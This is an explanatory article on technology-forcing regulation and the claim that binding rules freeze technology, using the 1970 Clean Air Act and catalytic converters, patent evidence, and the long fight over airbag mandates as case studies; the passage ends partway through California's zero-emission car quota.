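# Technology-forcing regulation, the Porter hypothesis and the claim that binding rules freeze technology

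## What is technology-forcing regulation, and what argument does it answer?

Technology-forcing regulation sets a binding requirement that existing technology cannot meet, at least not at acceptable cost. Firms get a deadline and have to work out the method themselves. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, calls the US Clean Air Act of 1970 probably the most famous American example. Congress ordered several industries to meet emission limits for which no technology yet existed. Carmakers eventually turned to the catalytic converter, which cleans exhaust before it leaves the tailpipe. The law also spurred the development of commercial scrubbers, which remove sulfur from power plant smoke.

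Supporters of binding rules cite these cases against the objection that regulation freezes technology. Whether the cases answer it depends on which version of the objection is made and on how much a single success can prove.

### The ossification argument

In the strongest version of the argument that binding rules freeze technology, a regulator who wants factories to pollute less finds the cleanest technique in use and requires it. Every factory installs it. Nobody in the industry then has much reason to look for anything better, because a firm that goes beyond the requirement spends money and gets nothing back. Jaffe, Newell and Stavins accept this much in a survey of the economics of environmental policy and technological change, where they write that such standards "tend to freeze the development of technologies" that could have cut pollution further.

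A firm can even end up worse off for inventing a cleaner method. Many American pollution permits require the "best available control technology". A firm that invents a cleaner method shows the regulator that it is available, and the regulator may then hold the firm to a stricter standard. The firm pays for the research and then for meeting the stricter standard. It comes out ahead only if its competitors find that standard harder to meet than it does.

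Meanwhile, revising the rule takes years. A better technique may appear abroad or in another industry, but a factory that adopts it either breaks the rule or has to argue for an exemption, so the old equipment stays. This is ossification as it applies to technology, where a rule keeps a technique in use after better ones exist. The argument is hard to dismiss because it holds even if regulators and firms all behave sensibly.

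Jaffe and colleagues themselves point out a weakness in this argument, which is that the regulated firm isn't the only possible inventor. An equipment maker that patents a better scrubber gains a market when the regulator tightens the standard, since every factory then has to buy one. A "best available" rule could therefore reward invention. Jaffe and colleagues caution that this works in theory, and that economists had done very little theoretical or empirical work on it.

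Administrative lawyers use "ossification" in a different sense, for what would more clearly be called slow rulemaking. In *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, McGarity (1992) argued that American agencies faced so many added procedures, required analyses and outside reviews when making rules that they were starting to look for less participatory alternatives. In the Center for Progressive Reform's *The Human Cost of Regulatory Ossification*, he blamed presidents, Congress and the courts together. He attributed the courts' share to the "hard look" doctrine, which requires an agency to take great pains to ensure that a rule's technical basis withstands judicial scrutiny. Prominent scholars embraced the diagnosis, but Yackee observed in the *George Washington Law Review* that nobody had yet put it to a serious empirical test.

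Slow rulemaking supports the ossification argument's premise that rules take years to revise, but it doesn't show that binding rules freeze technology. If a rule limits a factory's emissions and leaves the method open, the factory can replace old devices even if the agency takes a decade to revise the rule. Slow procedure also delays new strict rules as much as it delays corrections to outdated ones, so it isn't an argument for or against binding rules in themselves.

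### One chimney, several rules

How far the ossification argument applies depends on how the regulator writes the rule. In an invented example, a factory emits 10 kilograms of sulfur dioxide for every tonne of coal it burns, while the cleanest factories anywhere emit 4. Without a rule, the owner has little reason to change, since cleaning the smoke costs money and reduces output. Another essay by Jaffe, Newell and Stavins gives the example of a scrubber on a power plant, which reduces the electricity produced from the same fuel.

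| Kind of rule | What the factory must do | What it gains from a better technique |
|---|---|---|
| Design standard | Install a particular type of scrubber | Nothing; a different device breaks the rule even if it is cleaner |
| Technology-based standard | Emit no more than 4 kg, because the best existing plants manage 4 | Little, and perhaps a stricter limit later |
| Performance standard | Emit no more than a fixed amount, by any method | Savings, if the new method is cheaper; nothing for going below the limit |
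| Technology-forcing standard | Emit no more than 1 kg within five years, though no plant can do so today | A way to comply at all, and so to stay open |
| Emissions trading | Hold a permit for every kilogram, under a cap on the total from all factories | Money, since each kilogram it cuts frees a permit to sell |

The rows overlap because "design" and "performance" describe whether the rule fixes a device or a result, while "technology-based" and "technology-forcing" describe whether the required level is one the best plant already meets or one beyond it. A limit of 4 kilograms, met by any method, is therefore both a performance standard and a technology-based one, and a limit of 1 kilogram is a performance standard that forces technology. A technology-forcing rule can also name a device, if the device isn't finished yet. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*,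 describe rules that oblige firms to adopt a technology that experts believe will work once it has been perfected.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. Jaffe and colleagues apply "technology-based" to rules that specify the method or the equipment, so their warning about freezing technology is mostly about design standards. Much of that warning does not apply to rules that specify only the result.

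It may not escape in practice, though. Suppose the limit is 1 kilogram and only one company sells a scrubber that gets there. The rule leaves the method open, yet every factory buys the same machine, inspectors learn to look for it, and a newcomer with another approach has to persuade customers to risk a violation. Lee and colleagues quote the policy analyst Robert Leone, who describes one way this happens. Regulators sometimes base the requirement on a prototype, and the performance standard then works as a technology standard. The American rule that led to airbags worked this way from the start. On paper it limited the injuries to a dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash, but the Secretary of Transportation had publicly made clear to carmakers that he meant airbags.

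The other difficulty with forcing is deciding how strict the limit should be. A regulator can usually assume that some improvement on existing technology is possible but, as Jaffe and colleagues put it, can't know how much. A limit that is too loose forces no improvement, but if it is too tight, the deadline arrives with no solution and the regulator must either close factories or back down. Firms know more about the real cost than the regulator does, and they have a strong incentive to call it prohibitive. Jaffe and colleagues describe a theoretical answer by the economists Cadot and Sinclair-Desgagné, in which the government threatens regulation and then eases the threat in steps as the firm completes each stage of development.

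Many economists would rather avoid the guess and use a price. Taylor (2005) describes the dominant view, held by supporters of emissions trading and taxes, that these instruments induce more innovation than "command-and-control" rules and do so more continuously. As the last row of the table shows, a factory under a trading scheme earns something from every further kilogram it cuts, so it always has a reason to look for more cuts. Schmalensee and Stavins (2018), in *Policy Evolution under the Clean Air Act*, trace the growing use of market-based instruments in American policy from the 1970s to a peak in the 1990s.

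Theory supports the preference less clearly than its supporters suggest. In 1979 the economist Wesley Magat compared taxes, subsidies, permits, emission limits and technology standards in a formal model. Technology standards gave firms no incentive to innovate, as the ossification argument claims. But the plain emission limit did as well as taxes and permits, provided the regulator set all three to produce the same reduction at every point in time. This condition is demanding, because the regulator must tighten the limit as fast as a price would have pushed emissions down. Later work by Fischer and colleagues, which Jaffe and colleagues also summarise, found no ranking of instruments that holds in general. The order depends, among other things, on what innovation costs and how easily rivals can copy the innovator. The only clear distinction in the theory is therefore between rules that prescribe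 a technique and all other instruments.

### Where the term comes from

The best-known legal statement of technology forcing is the US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Union Electric v. EPA*. The opinion takes the phrase "technology-forcing character" from the Court's 1975 decision in *Train v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

Union Electric ran three coal-fired plants around St. Louis. Under the 1970 Act each state had to write a plan for meeting national air quality standards, and Missouri's plan, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) approved in 1972, limited the plants' sulfur dioxide emissions. The company didn't challenge the approval within the 30 days allowed, and instead got one-year variances from state and local agencies. In 1974, after two of the three variances had expired, the EPA notified the company that its plants were in violation. The company went to court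 only after that notice, claiming that compliance had become economically and technologically impossible.

The justices unanimously held that impossibility was not a reason to overturn the plan. They said Congress had designed the requirements to make polluters develop devices that "might at the time appear to be economically or technologically infeasible". The House had wanted the health standards met "within a reasonable time", but the Senate insisted on three years, whether or not that was possible, to rule out claims of infeasibility. A state could go further than federal law required, and could decide to force technology knowing that it would lose an industry if the attempt failed.

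Kramer, in *The 1977 Clean Air Act Amendments*, describes this as an all-or-nothing strategy in which firms must develop the technology or shut down. The Court's opinion is somewhat milder. It listed several places where a company could still plead infeasibility, beginning with the state agency that drafts the plan. A governor could ask the EPA for a two-year extension, or later for a one-year postponement, and the EPA could allow a violator a "reasonable" time to comply. Provisions like these, which delay or soften a standard that proves unattainable or too costly, are called safety valves. They matter for judging any technology-forcing rule because a firm that expects relief has less reason to invent.

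The legal doctrine explains why a government may set standards that existing technology cannot meet. It gives no reason to expect firms to do well under those standards, so defenders of regulation usually turn to economics for one. The Porter hypothesis, named after the Harvard business scholar Michael Porter, holds that well-designed environmental regulation can trigger innovation that offsets some or all of the cost of complying. Only its strongest version holds that the gains exceed the costs.

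### What a success story has to show

Lee and colleagues write that technology-forcing rules are generally acknowledged to have driven innovation, and they cite cars, scrubbers and the replacement of ozone-depleting chemicals. Jaffe and colleagues complain that hardly anyone had analysed such rules. Both can be right, because it is easy to collect cases in which a new technology followed a rule but much harder to determine what the rule contributed.

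A single example is often used to support three claims: that the rule induced innovation, that it didn't later block better techniques, and that its benefits exceeded its costs. Some of these can be true while others are false. Suppose the 1-kilogram limit leads to a new scrubber, but for the next twenty years inspectors equate compliance with using that scrubber, so a cleaner way of burning coal is never tried. The limit would have induced innovation and then blocked a better technique, but its benefits could still have exceeded its costs if the cleaner air saved many lives. Each claim also needs its own comparison with what would have happened without the rule.

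Apparent induced innovation may be technology that was coming anyway. Newell and colleagues, whose work Jaffe and colleagues summarise, checked this for home appliances. They modelled the energy efficiency of appliances on sale in the United States between 1958 and 1993, then simulated the same years with different energy prices and standards. A substantial share of the improvement came with the passage of time, but energy prices and efficiency standards also contributed significantly. Had energy prices stayed at their 1973 level, the average air conditioner or gas water heater on offer in 1993 would have been a quarter to a half less efficient. Rising prices also brought new models onto the market, whereas the standards worked mostly by removing the worst ones, so a rule can improve an industry's average without much invention.

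Historians have to use judgement to decide whether the technologies would have emerged without regulation. Johnson poses this question explicitly and concludes that carmakers were unlikely to have tackled emissions on their own. She adds that the engineering later "gained a life of its own", which makes it hard to say where the rule's contribution ends. Lee and colleagues compare emission rules with safety rules, which the same carmakers faced from about 1970 under two different agencies, with very different results. They regard this as close to an ideal natural experiment. It is a good way to learn why one forcing rule did better than another, but it can't show what carmakers would have done under no rule at all, since they were regulated in both cases.

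Ossification is even harder to rule out, because the evidence would be a technique that never appeared. Greening and colleagues studied American refrigerators after the federal efficiency standards of 1990 and 1993 and found that quality-adjusted prices kept falling. This doesn't rule out ossification, because refrigerator prices had been falling since long before the standards, and Jaffe and colleagues point out that the standards may have slowed the fall.

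Weighing the costs and benefits of a rule means counting its effects on the rest of the economy. If a carmaker moves a hundred engineers from engines to exhaust systems, the exhaust systems improve, but fewer engineers are left to improve the engines. Jaffe and colleagues warn that where research staff are scarce, induced innovation displaces other innovation, and the loss may cancel the gain in the regulated industry. Compliance spending alone doesn't show whether a policy is working. When invention makes each kilogram of pollution cheaper to remove, it becomes worth removing more, so total spending can rise even when the policy is going well.

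Someone who says that a rule froze an industry has the same burden, because that is also a claim about what would have happened without the rule. They have to show that a better technique was within reach, that firms would have adopted it, and that the rule, rather than cost or habit, stopped them.

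## How did the 1970 Clean Air Act bring about the catalytic converter?

Carmakers had known for more than a decade before the 1970 Act that a catalyst could clean exhaust, but they had not put one on a production car. Their behavior before the Act is much of the evidence on what they would have done without it.

The idea for the catalytic converter came from the car industry itself, according to *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), a history of the converter written for the US Department of Transportation. In 1951 the chemist A.J. Haagen-Smit showed that car exhaust was a main cause of smog in Southern California, and in 1955 the American manufacturers set up a joint committee to study the problem. In 1957 its engineers reported that the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, which are mostly unburned fuel, was an oxidation catalyst, a coated surface in the exhaust system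 on which the leftover fuel reacts with oxygen. They also warned against expecting one on a car soon, because they still had trouble with noise, heat, size and slow warm-up, and the lead in petrol ruined the catalyst.

California then passed a law in 1963 that would require exhaust controls within a year of the state certifying that practical devices were available at a reasonable cost. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they couldn't fit controls before the 1967 models. In June California certified four devices, three of which were oxidation catalysts from outside suppliers, such as the chemical company Universal Oil Products (UOP). By August the carmakers had found that they could equip the 1966 models with devices of their own.

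None of those devices was a catalyst. Chrysler adjusted the carburettor and spark timing so that the engine burned a leaner mixture, with less fuel for the same air. General Motors (GM), Ford and American Motors made similar changes and added an air pump. Only Chrysler's system was cheaper than the suppliers' devices, and the others cost about the same, so price doesn't fully explain why the carmakers chose their own. By using their own systems, they also avoided involving the suppliers in their engines. Whatever their reasons, the limit was loose enough that they could meet it by tuning their engines.

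By 1969 Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, considered the work finished. Johnson describes a paper Heinen gave that year, "We've done the job—What's next?", in which he argued that reducing emissions further would cost the country $10 billion and probably reduce fuel economy.

### The limits and the way out

Congress set emission limits that engine tuning could not meet. From model year 1975, a new car could emit no more than 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and from 1976 no more than 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides. Each limit was about 90% below the levels of 1970 or 1971, and a car had to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles.

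The Act gave carmakers one form of relief, which was that the EPA's Administrator could suspend the limits for one year only. The provision's text appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency* (1973). To suspend the limits, he had to find that doing so was essential to the public interest or to public health and welfare, and that the company had made all good-faith efforts to meet them. The company also had to establish that the technology was unavailable, and neither a study by the National Academy of Sciences nor any other information he had could indicate otherwise.

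Volvo applied first, in March 1972, and Chrysler, Ford, GM and the truck maker International Harvester followed. At the hearings that spring, the carmakers said that nobody could mass-produce the technology in time. Engelhard, a precious-metals company that was developing a converter with its customer Ford, disagreed. It had run a converter for 25,000 miles within the 1975 limits and saw no reason why one shouldn't last 50,000. Ford answered that Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and ash-free oil that drivers wouldn't be able to buy in 1975.

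EPA Administrator William Ruckelshaus refused the suspension in May. Later that year Engelhard announced a full 50,000-mile run, and Ford objected that the test hadn't followed the EPA's driving cycle. By then Ford had contracted to buy up to 60% of its converters from Engelhard. Chrysler dropped Engelhard as a supplier, and Engelhard's officials said this was punishment for speaking out. Chrysler said it had switched for economic reasons.

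Through the dispute, the EPA gained Engelhard as a second source on what was possible, since the company had a converter to sell and no other car parts business to protect.

The American companies went to court, and in February 1973, in *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus*, the federal appeals court in Washington sent their applications back to the EPA. As Ruckelshaus summarised the opinion, the court thought that wrongly refusing a suspension would be worse than granting one the companies didn't need. If he refused and the technology wasn't ready, car production could fall, with grave effects on jobs and the economy. An unnecessary suspension would keep the air dirtier for longer. The court therefore wanted a high degree of confidence that the 1975 limits were achievable, and a detailed defence of the method behind any prediction.

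That shifted part of the burden of proof to the EPA. The statute required the companies to show that the technology was unavailable, but now the agency had to defend its forecast that the technology would arrive. Every technology-forcing standard depends on such a forecast, so a court that demands near-certainty can undo a standard without striking it down.

Ruckelshaus granted the suspension on 11 April 1973, after two more weeks of hearings, but he used the interim limits to ensure that some cars would still need converters. He mainly feared that fitting converters to every car in the first year would cause parts shortages and faulty assembly severe enough to disrupt the economy. California accounted for about a tenth of new car sales, so he set limits there that in his judgement would require a converter on every passenger car. For the rest of the country, he set limits he thought most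 models could meet without one. Ford and GM had proposed starting in California, and he wrote that he was holding them to it. In July the EPA also suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for a year.

The table gives the main figures in grams per mile, with two later entries for comparison.

| | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car without any controls | 8.7 | 87 | 3.5 |
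| National limits for 1974 | 3.0 | 28 | 3.1 |
| The Act's original limits for 1976 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| Interim limits for 1975, California | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| Interim limits for 1975, other states | 1.5 | 15 | 3.1 |
| Volvo test cars, 1976 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.17 |
| National limits for 1981, as amended in 1977 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 1.0 |

Ford and Chrysler still weren't satisfied, and asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years. Two competitors weakened their case. One was Honda, which had developed an engine called the CVCC (compound vortex controlled combustion). It keeps a fuel-rich mixture at the top of the cylinder and a lean one below it, so the fuel burns more completely and leaves less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide. In December 1972 the EPA certified that this engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter, and Ford and Chrysler both held licences to build it.

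GM officials testified that converters were ready for the 1975 models and would save enough fuel to cover their $150 price. By one estimate, GM had spent $215 million on converters, and its cars had the worst fuel economy of any American carmaker's. Congress left the interim limits in place and moved the original 1975 limits to 1977.

GM put converters on all its 1975 cars, including small ones that could have met the interim limits without them. Chrysler put them on 75% of its cars, Ford on 70% and American Motors on a third. Because the converter cleaned the exhaust, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again. So the Act explains why GM developed the converter at such expense, but by 1975 GM also had commercial reasons to fit it.

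### How the converters work

The 1975 converters were oxidation catalysts. As exhaust passes over the metal coating, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead bonds to the metal and stops it from catalysing the reaction. Refiners added lead to petrol to prevent engine knock, so the carmakers couldn't solve the problem alone. In 1957 the industry's engineers had thought a lead-resistant catalyst would be more practical than lead-free fuel. The lead eventually had to be removed from petrol, after negotiations between the government, the oil industry and the carmakers that, by Johnson's account, satisfied none of them.

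An oxidation catalyst does not remove nitrogen oxides, which form when combustion temperatures exceed about 1,600 degrees Celsius. Hot, thorough combustion also burns up hydrocarbons, so engineers in the 1960s had often raised temperatures to reduce them, which increased nitrogen oxides. To reduce nitrogen oxides, carmakers fed some exhaust back into the engine and delayed the spark, but both measures increased fuel consumption and made cars less pleasant to drive.

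The three-way converter avoids this trade-off. Adding rhodium to the platinum lets the catalyst also break nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and oxygen. But carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons need oxygen to react with, while nitrogen oxides break down poorly in excess oxygen. All three reactions work well only when the engine takes in about 14.5 parts of air to 1 part of fuel, which is just enough air to burn the fuel completely. With more air, nitrogen oxides get through, and with less, carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons do.

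Keeping the engine within that narrow range takes a feedback loop. A sensor measures the oxygen left in the exhaust, and a small computer uses the readings to repeatedly adjust the fuel supply through the injectors or an electronically controlled carburettor. The three-way converter therefore wasn't practical until both a catalyst and cheap electronics were available.

### Who did the inventing

Companies outside the car industry did most of the work on the catalytic converter. UOP started research on converters in 1957 and proposed a three-way version in 1973. Engelhard made the catalyst for the first production system, and the German company Bosch supplied the oxygen sensor, the electronic control and the fuel injection. Dexter judges that Volvo and Saab, which introduced the system in their cars, contributed comparatively little to the engineering.

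The two Swedish carmakers had a reason to adopt the three-way converter first. Swedish wages were soaring and the krona was rising against the dollar, so their cars were getting expensive in America, and both companies already marketed themselves on advanced engineering. GM and Ford had the money but not the same incentive. Early in 1975, GM's vice president for environmental affairs called the three-way converter "a theoretical possibility".

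In June 1976 the California Air Resources Board published results for four Volvos with the new system. Even with 50,000 miles of wear factored in, their emissions were below the Act's original limits for all three pollutants. The cars also averaged 21.6 miles per gallon, better than the dirtier Volvos sold in the other states, because their engines no longer needed recirculated exhaust or a delayed spark.

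Ford's chief of car engineering dismissed the announcement as "half a press release", and the critics had some fair points. The sensor needed replacing every 15,000 miles. The system had run only on four-cylinder engines, and it needed fuel injection, which cost $150 more than a carburettor. The catalyst used about one part of rhodium to five of platinum, while South African mines yield roughly one to nineteen. GM and Ford used an electronic carburettor instead of fuel injection, and by 1980 manufacturers were selling six- and eight-cylinder cars with three-way converters. The sensor became a replacement part that cost owners $10 to $15.

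The Volvo results came out while Congress was considering whether to postpone the limits to 1985 and perhaps drop the nitrogen oxide requirement. The EPA had already granted another year's delay in 1975 over a fear that converters would emit dangerous amounts of sulfates, which they didn't. In the 1977 amendments, Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the other two to 1981, and raised the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams. The rule had created demand for the system, and Dexter thinks the limits would have been much weaker if foreign producers hadn't shown that it was practical.

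In model year 1977, Volvo was selling cars that met Congress's original 1976 limits, one year late, though it planned only about 10,000 of them. GM scheduled three-way converters for all its American cars in 1981, five years late and under a nitrogen oxide limit two and a half times as high as the original. Congress had judged fairly well what engineers could do but had badly underestimated how long the whole industry would take to do it.

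### What the patents show

Lee and colleagues tried to measure how much inventive activity the rule induced across the industry, which a case history can't show, by counting patents. They collected 2,108 successful American patent applications by firms for emission control technology between 1968 and 1998. They searched by keyword and patent class, then read the abstracts to remove irrelevant patents, such as those for power plant catalysts. Patenting rose in the 1970s and fell in the 1980s, when no stricter federal limits were on the way. It rose again in the 1990s, after Congress tightened the limits in 1990.

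To test whether regulation explained this pattern, they used a negative binomial regression, a standard method for data that consist of counts. In simplified form the model is:

expected patents in year *t* = exp(constant + *a* × log of compliance cost in the previous year + *b* × all automotive patents in year *t* + a separate term for year *t*)

Compliance cost, the estimated spending on emission control devices, is a proxy for how strict the rules were. Including total automotive patents controls for the general trend in car research. If stricter rules induced innovation, the coefficient *a* should be positive. The estimate was −0.085 with a standard error of 0.088, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

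Lee and colleagues reply that the coefficient averages over the whole period, including the quiet 1980s, and so understates the effect in the decades on either side. The timing of the variable may matter more. Firms invent a device before they spend money installing it. Costs rose steeply from 1980 to 1984 as three-way converters spread, but the patenting that led to them was already over. A model that relates spending to patents a year later therefore misses this earlier patenting.

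Their case for an effect therefore depends on the separate year terms. These reach 1.49 in 1976, are near zero in the late 1980s and rise again to 1.35 in 1993. A value of 1.49 means about four and a half times as many patents as in the comparison years, with the other variables held constant. Lee and colleagues point out that the peaks come shortly before deadlines, when one would expect firms to be inventing.

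That is suggestive, but a year term picks up everything that happened in that year, including cheaper microprocessors and Japan's own strict limits for 1978. The published model also appears to have as many coefficients as observations. It has 31 coefficients, and an average of 68 patents a year over 31 years gives the full 2,108, so each year appears to be a single observation. Such a model can fit any series of numbers perfectly, so its year terms would be little more than an adjusted restatement of the patent counts and couldn't test an explanation of them.

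The separate results for catalysts and electronic controls are more informative. The year terms for catalysts peak in 1973, two years before oxidation converters went on sale, and those for electronics peak in 1976, as carmakers turned to the three-way system. The order of invention matches the order in which the limits came due. Falling microprocessor prices could partly explain the 1976 peak, but not the 1973 one.

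American firms held only 865 of the patents. After Lee and colleagues controlled for foreign patenting and foreign market share, American firms still showed unusually high activity from 1972 to 1974, but the effect faded by 1975. Lee, Veloso and Hounshell presented such a lead over foreign rivals as new evidence for the Porter hypothesis in a companion paper, *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation* (2007). In the published version, *Linking induced technological change, and environmental regulation* (2011), they call the lead temporary. Patenting more than foreign competitors would support the claim that regulation induces innovation, but it wouldn't show that the innovation paid for itself.

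### What it cost

The oxidation converter added about $110 to the price of a car in 1975. GM's first three-way systems, on some 1978 models in California, cost the company $165 to $185 each, and it raised the price by $100. Lee and colleagues cite a 1990 EPA estimate of $746 a car for all the controls needed to cut emissions to 90% below their pre-1970 level. The tighter limits of 1994 added about $97. Prices in general more than doubled between 1975 and 1990, so the early and late figures aren't directly comparable.

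GM's claim that the converter would pay for itself in fuel was based on a comparison with cars that earlier emission controls had already made less efficient. A car with no controls would have needed neither the converter nor the fixes it replaced. On these figures, the converter made a strict limit much cheaper to meet, but the main benefit was cleaner air, which doesn't appear in a carmaker's accounts.

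### Did the three-way catalyst shut out lean-burn engines?

Chrysler had been developing an alternative to the catalytic converter, a lean-burn engine that ran on about 18 parts of air to 1 of fuel instead of the usual 15 to 1. A computer timed each spark so that the thin mixture burned completely. The engine saved fuel, and Chrysler designed it to meet the limits then in force without a converter or an air pump. The company planned to put it in 200,000 cars for model year 1976, starting in the autumn of 1975, but delayed the launch until January and cut the number to 65,000. Dexter quotes a *New York Times* report that some observers blamed the regulatory climate more than technical trouble. Chrysler had said that freezing the limits through 1979 could "open new doors" for lean-burn.

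The engine couldn't by itself meet the nitrogen oxide limit due in 1977, and a three-way converter couldn't help, because exhaust from such a lean mixture contains too much oxygen for the converter to remove nitrogen oxides. Honda's CVCC had the same problem at the strictest limits. Carmakers had to choose between running lean and using a three-way converter, and the nitrogen oxide limit largely forced them to choose the converter. Both alternatives were used only on their inventors' own cars.

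Excluding lean-burn engines doesn't by itself show that the rule froze technology. They saved fuel but didn't sufficiently reduce a pollutant that Congress had specifically decided to cut, and a limit is supposed to exclude techniques that don't meet it. It's also unclear whether lean-burn had the advantage on fuel, since the Volvo with a three-way catalytic converter also improved its mileage.

A more serious version of the complaint is that regulators fitted the limits to the converter. Ruckelshaus wrote that he was tightening California's carbon monoxide limit to make sure carmakers used catalysts there. The California board used the Volvo results to argue for a national nitrogen oxide limit of 0.4 grams by 1981. Dexter concludes that the three-way converter helped keep in place limits so strict that most cars could meet them only with that device. Although written as performance standards,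 the limits came close to prescribing a device. If Congress had held nitrogen oxides at 3.1 grams into the 1980s, as President Ford and Chrysler wanted, more companies might have built lean engines and looked for other ways to clean their exhaust. Nobody can know how good those engines would have become, and the air would have been dirtier while companies developed them.

In 1979 Dexter asked the same question, whether the converter's success had held back technologies that might eventually prove superior, and answered only that "time will tell". The history of direct fuel injection, which Johnson describes, provides part of the answer. Direct injection lets a computer change the mixture continuously, so a warm engine under no load can run very lean. Ford tried an early version, called PROCO, in the late 1970s but cancelled it when it failed to meet the tightening limits. Engineers needed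 well over a decade more to perfect the technique, which then helped carmakers meet nitrogen oxide limits stricter than those that had stopped PROCO.

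## When has technology forcing stalled or missed its target?

Carmakers faced a federal deadline of July 1973 to install a crash protection device that worked without the occupant's help, which in practice meant an airbag. Airbags did not become compulsory in all new passenger cars until September 1997. The same carmakers had fitted catalytic converters to most new American cars by 1975.

### Airbags and the seat-belt interlock

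In 1970 roughly a fifth of American vehicles still had no seat belts, and only 25 to 30% of motorists wore them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Congress created that year, issued a rule requiring "passive restraints", which work even if the occupant does nothing. Carmakers had until July 1973 to install them for the front seats and until July 1974 for the rest.

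Chrysler and others challenged the rule in court. In 1972 a federal appeals court ruled that NHTSA could require technology that didn't exist yet, but found that the agency hadn't specified the crash-test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective. NHTSA had to postpone the requirement while it wrote a better specification.

By then the agency had also given carmakers an alternative to airbags. In October 1971 it accepted the ignition interlock, which keeps a car from starting until the people in front buckle their belts. Ford put off airbags and chose the interlock, as did most of the industry for its 1974 models. Drivers hated it, partly because a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. In October 1974 Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring interlocks and reserved the power to veto later standards that called for anything other than belts.

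GM did try to sell airbags. Lee and colleagues describe how it put them in 1,000 Chevrolets for field tests in model year 1973, ordered 100,000 sensor systems from the supplier Eaton, and offered airbags as an option on some models from 1974. By 1976 it had sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags, even though those cars didn't need the interlock. Sales were poor, but they reflect what buyers chose when no competing car had to have airbags. GM then stopped offering airbags and joined the other carmakers in opposing the rule.

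Over the next decade the requirement depended on who ran the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent. Secretary William Coleman suspended it in 1976. He considered passive restraints feasible and affordable, but expected the public to resist them as it had resisted the interlock. His successor, Brock Adams, restored the requirement in 1977, with a phase-in from model year 1982. The Reagan administration delayed it, then cancelled it in October 1981. By then carmakers planned to comply by fitting automatic seat belts in about 99% of their cars, and owners could permanently detach most of these belts. NHTSA argued that it could no longer be confident the requirement would save many lives.

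Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983) the Supreme Court held that the cancellation was arbitrary. The Court reasoned that if detachable belts were the problem, NHTSA should at least have considered requiring airbags, an option it hadn't discussed. The justices counted about 60 rulemaking notices and wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag". They sent the matter back to the agency but didn't order airbags.

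In 1984 NHTSA issued a new rule requiring passive restraints in 10% of 1987 models, 25% of 1988 models, 40% of 1989 models and all cars from 1990. The rule still allowed automatic belts, and it would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the population had passed adequate seat-belt laws by April 1989, but too few did. Chrysler made airbags standard in all its domestic cars in 1988, and Ford began installing them in 1989. In 1991 Congress specifically required airbags and set the 1997 deadline.

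Researchers disagree about why carmakers came to accept airbags. The policy scholar John Graham, whom Lee and colleagues cite, credited customers who had become willing to pay for safety. The case study *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* likewise concludes that shifts in demand and the carmakers' own strategies largely offset the potential cost of the rules. Regulation and demand probably both mattered. The 1984 rule required Chrysler to install some form of automatic restraint by 1990, and demand helps explain why it chose the airbag over a cheaper automatic belt.

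### Did the regulator fail, or the technology?

Gerard and Lave (2007), in *Experiments in technology forcing*, attribute the different outcomes for airbags and converters to politics and the regulatory process. They reject the idea that airbags were more complex or costlier to adopt. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of an earlier version of the argument, carmakers had a better chance of wearing NHTSA down because it could postpone its own standard, while the EPA needed Congress to delay the emission limits.

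Lee and colleagues object that this treats the technology as a black box. GM's introduction of an airbag in 1973 didn't mean the technology was ready for every car, especially since carmakers and suppliers had to develop the system together. Later events partly support this objection. GM and Ford dropped their optional airbags amid poor sales and controversy over the danger to people sitting out of position, and in 1998 Congress required designs that posed less risk to infants and children.

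But Lee and colleagues measure patents, not complexity or supplier relations, and their results fit Gerard and Lave's explanation at least as well as their own. They found 6,357 successful patent applications for safety technology between 1968 and 1998, about three times the number for emission control, though the search also covered tyres and anti-theft devices. Safety patenting rose and fell in the same decades as emission-control patenting. If invention followed much the same course in both fields, the obvious remaining difference is whether carmakers had to install what they and their suppliers had invented.

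They had found no clear relationship between emission-control patents and the previous year's compliance costs. When they ran the same regression for safety technology, the relationship was statistically significant. For individual devices, it held for airbags but not for seat belts. They take this as evidence that regulation drove airbag invention, contrary to Graham's view that the market did.

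The test can't really separate the effect of the rule from the effect of customers' demand. Its measure of compliance cost includes front airbags, so it rises as airbags spread for either reason. American firms patented unusually often from 1986 to 1990, after the new rule but also just as customers began to want airbags.

The government repeatedly postponed the emission limits too, so the power to delay doesn't explain everything either. The difference was the rule that applied in the meantime. When the EPA suspended the 1975 limits, it set interim limits that still required converters on Californian cars, so suppliers had orders to fill. When the Department of Transportation suspended the passive restraint requirement, cars with ordinary belts were legal, so no carmaker needed airbags.

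Enforcement was therefore the main failure. The 1974 airbag was immature, but GM could build and sell it. A smaller first step, such as requiring passive restraints in a fixed share of each company's cars, might have kept development going, but NHTSA didn't adopt such a step until 1984.

### California's zero-emission quota

In 1990 the California Air Resources Board required the seven largest carmakers in the state to make 2% of the cars they offered for sale in 1998 free of exhaust emissions, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. GM had shown a prototype electric car, the Impact, in January 1990, which encouraged regulators to think the goal was achievable.

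Building electric cars was a much bigger change for carmakers than adding catalytic converters to existing engines, because an electric car replaces the engine and makes much of the company's expertise obsolete. Lee and colleagues call such inventions "competence-destroying" and suggest that performance standards may be especially useful in these cases, because established firms resist radical technology even when they have clear incentives to adopt it.

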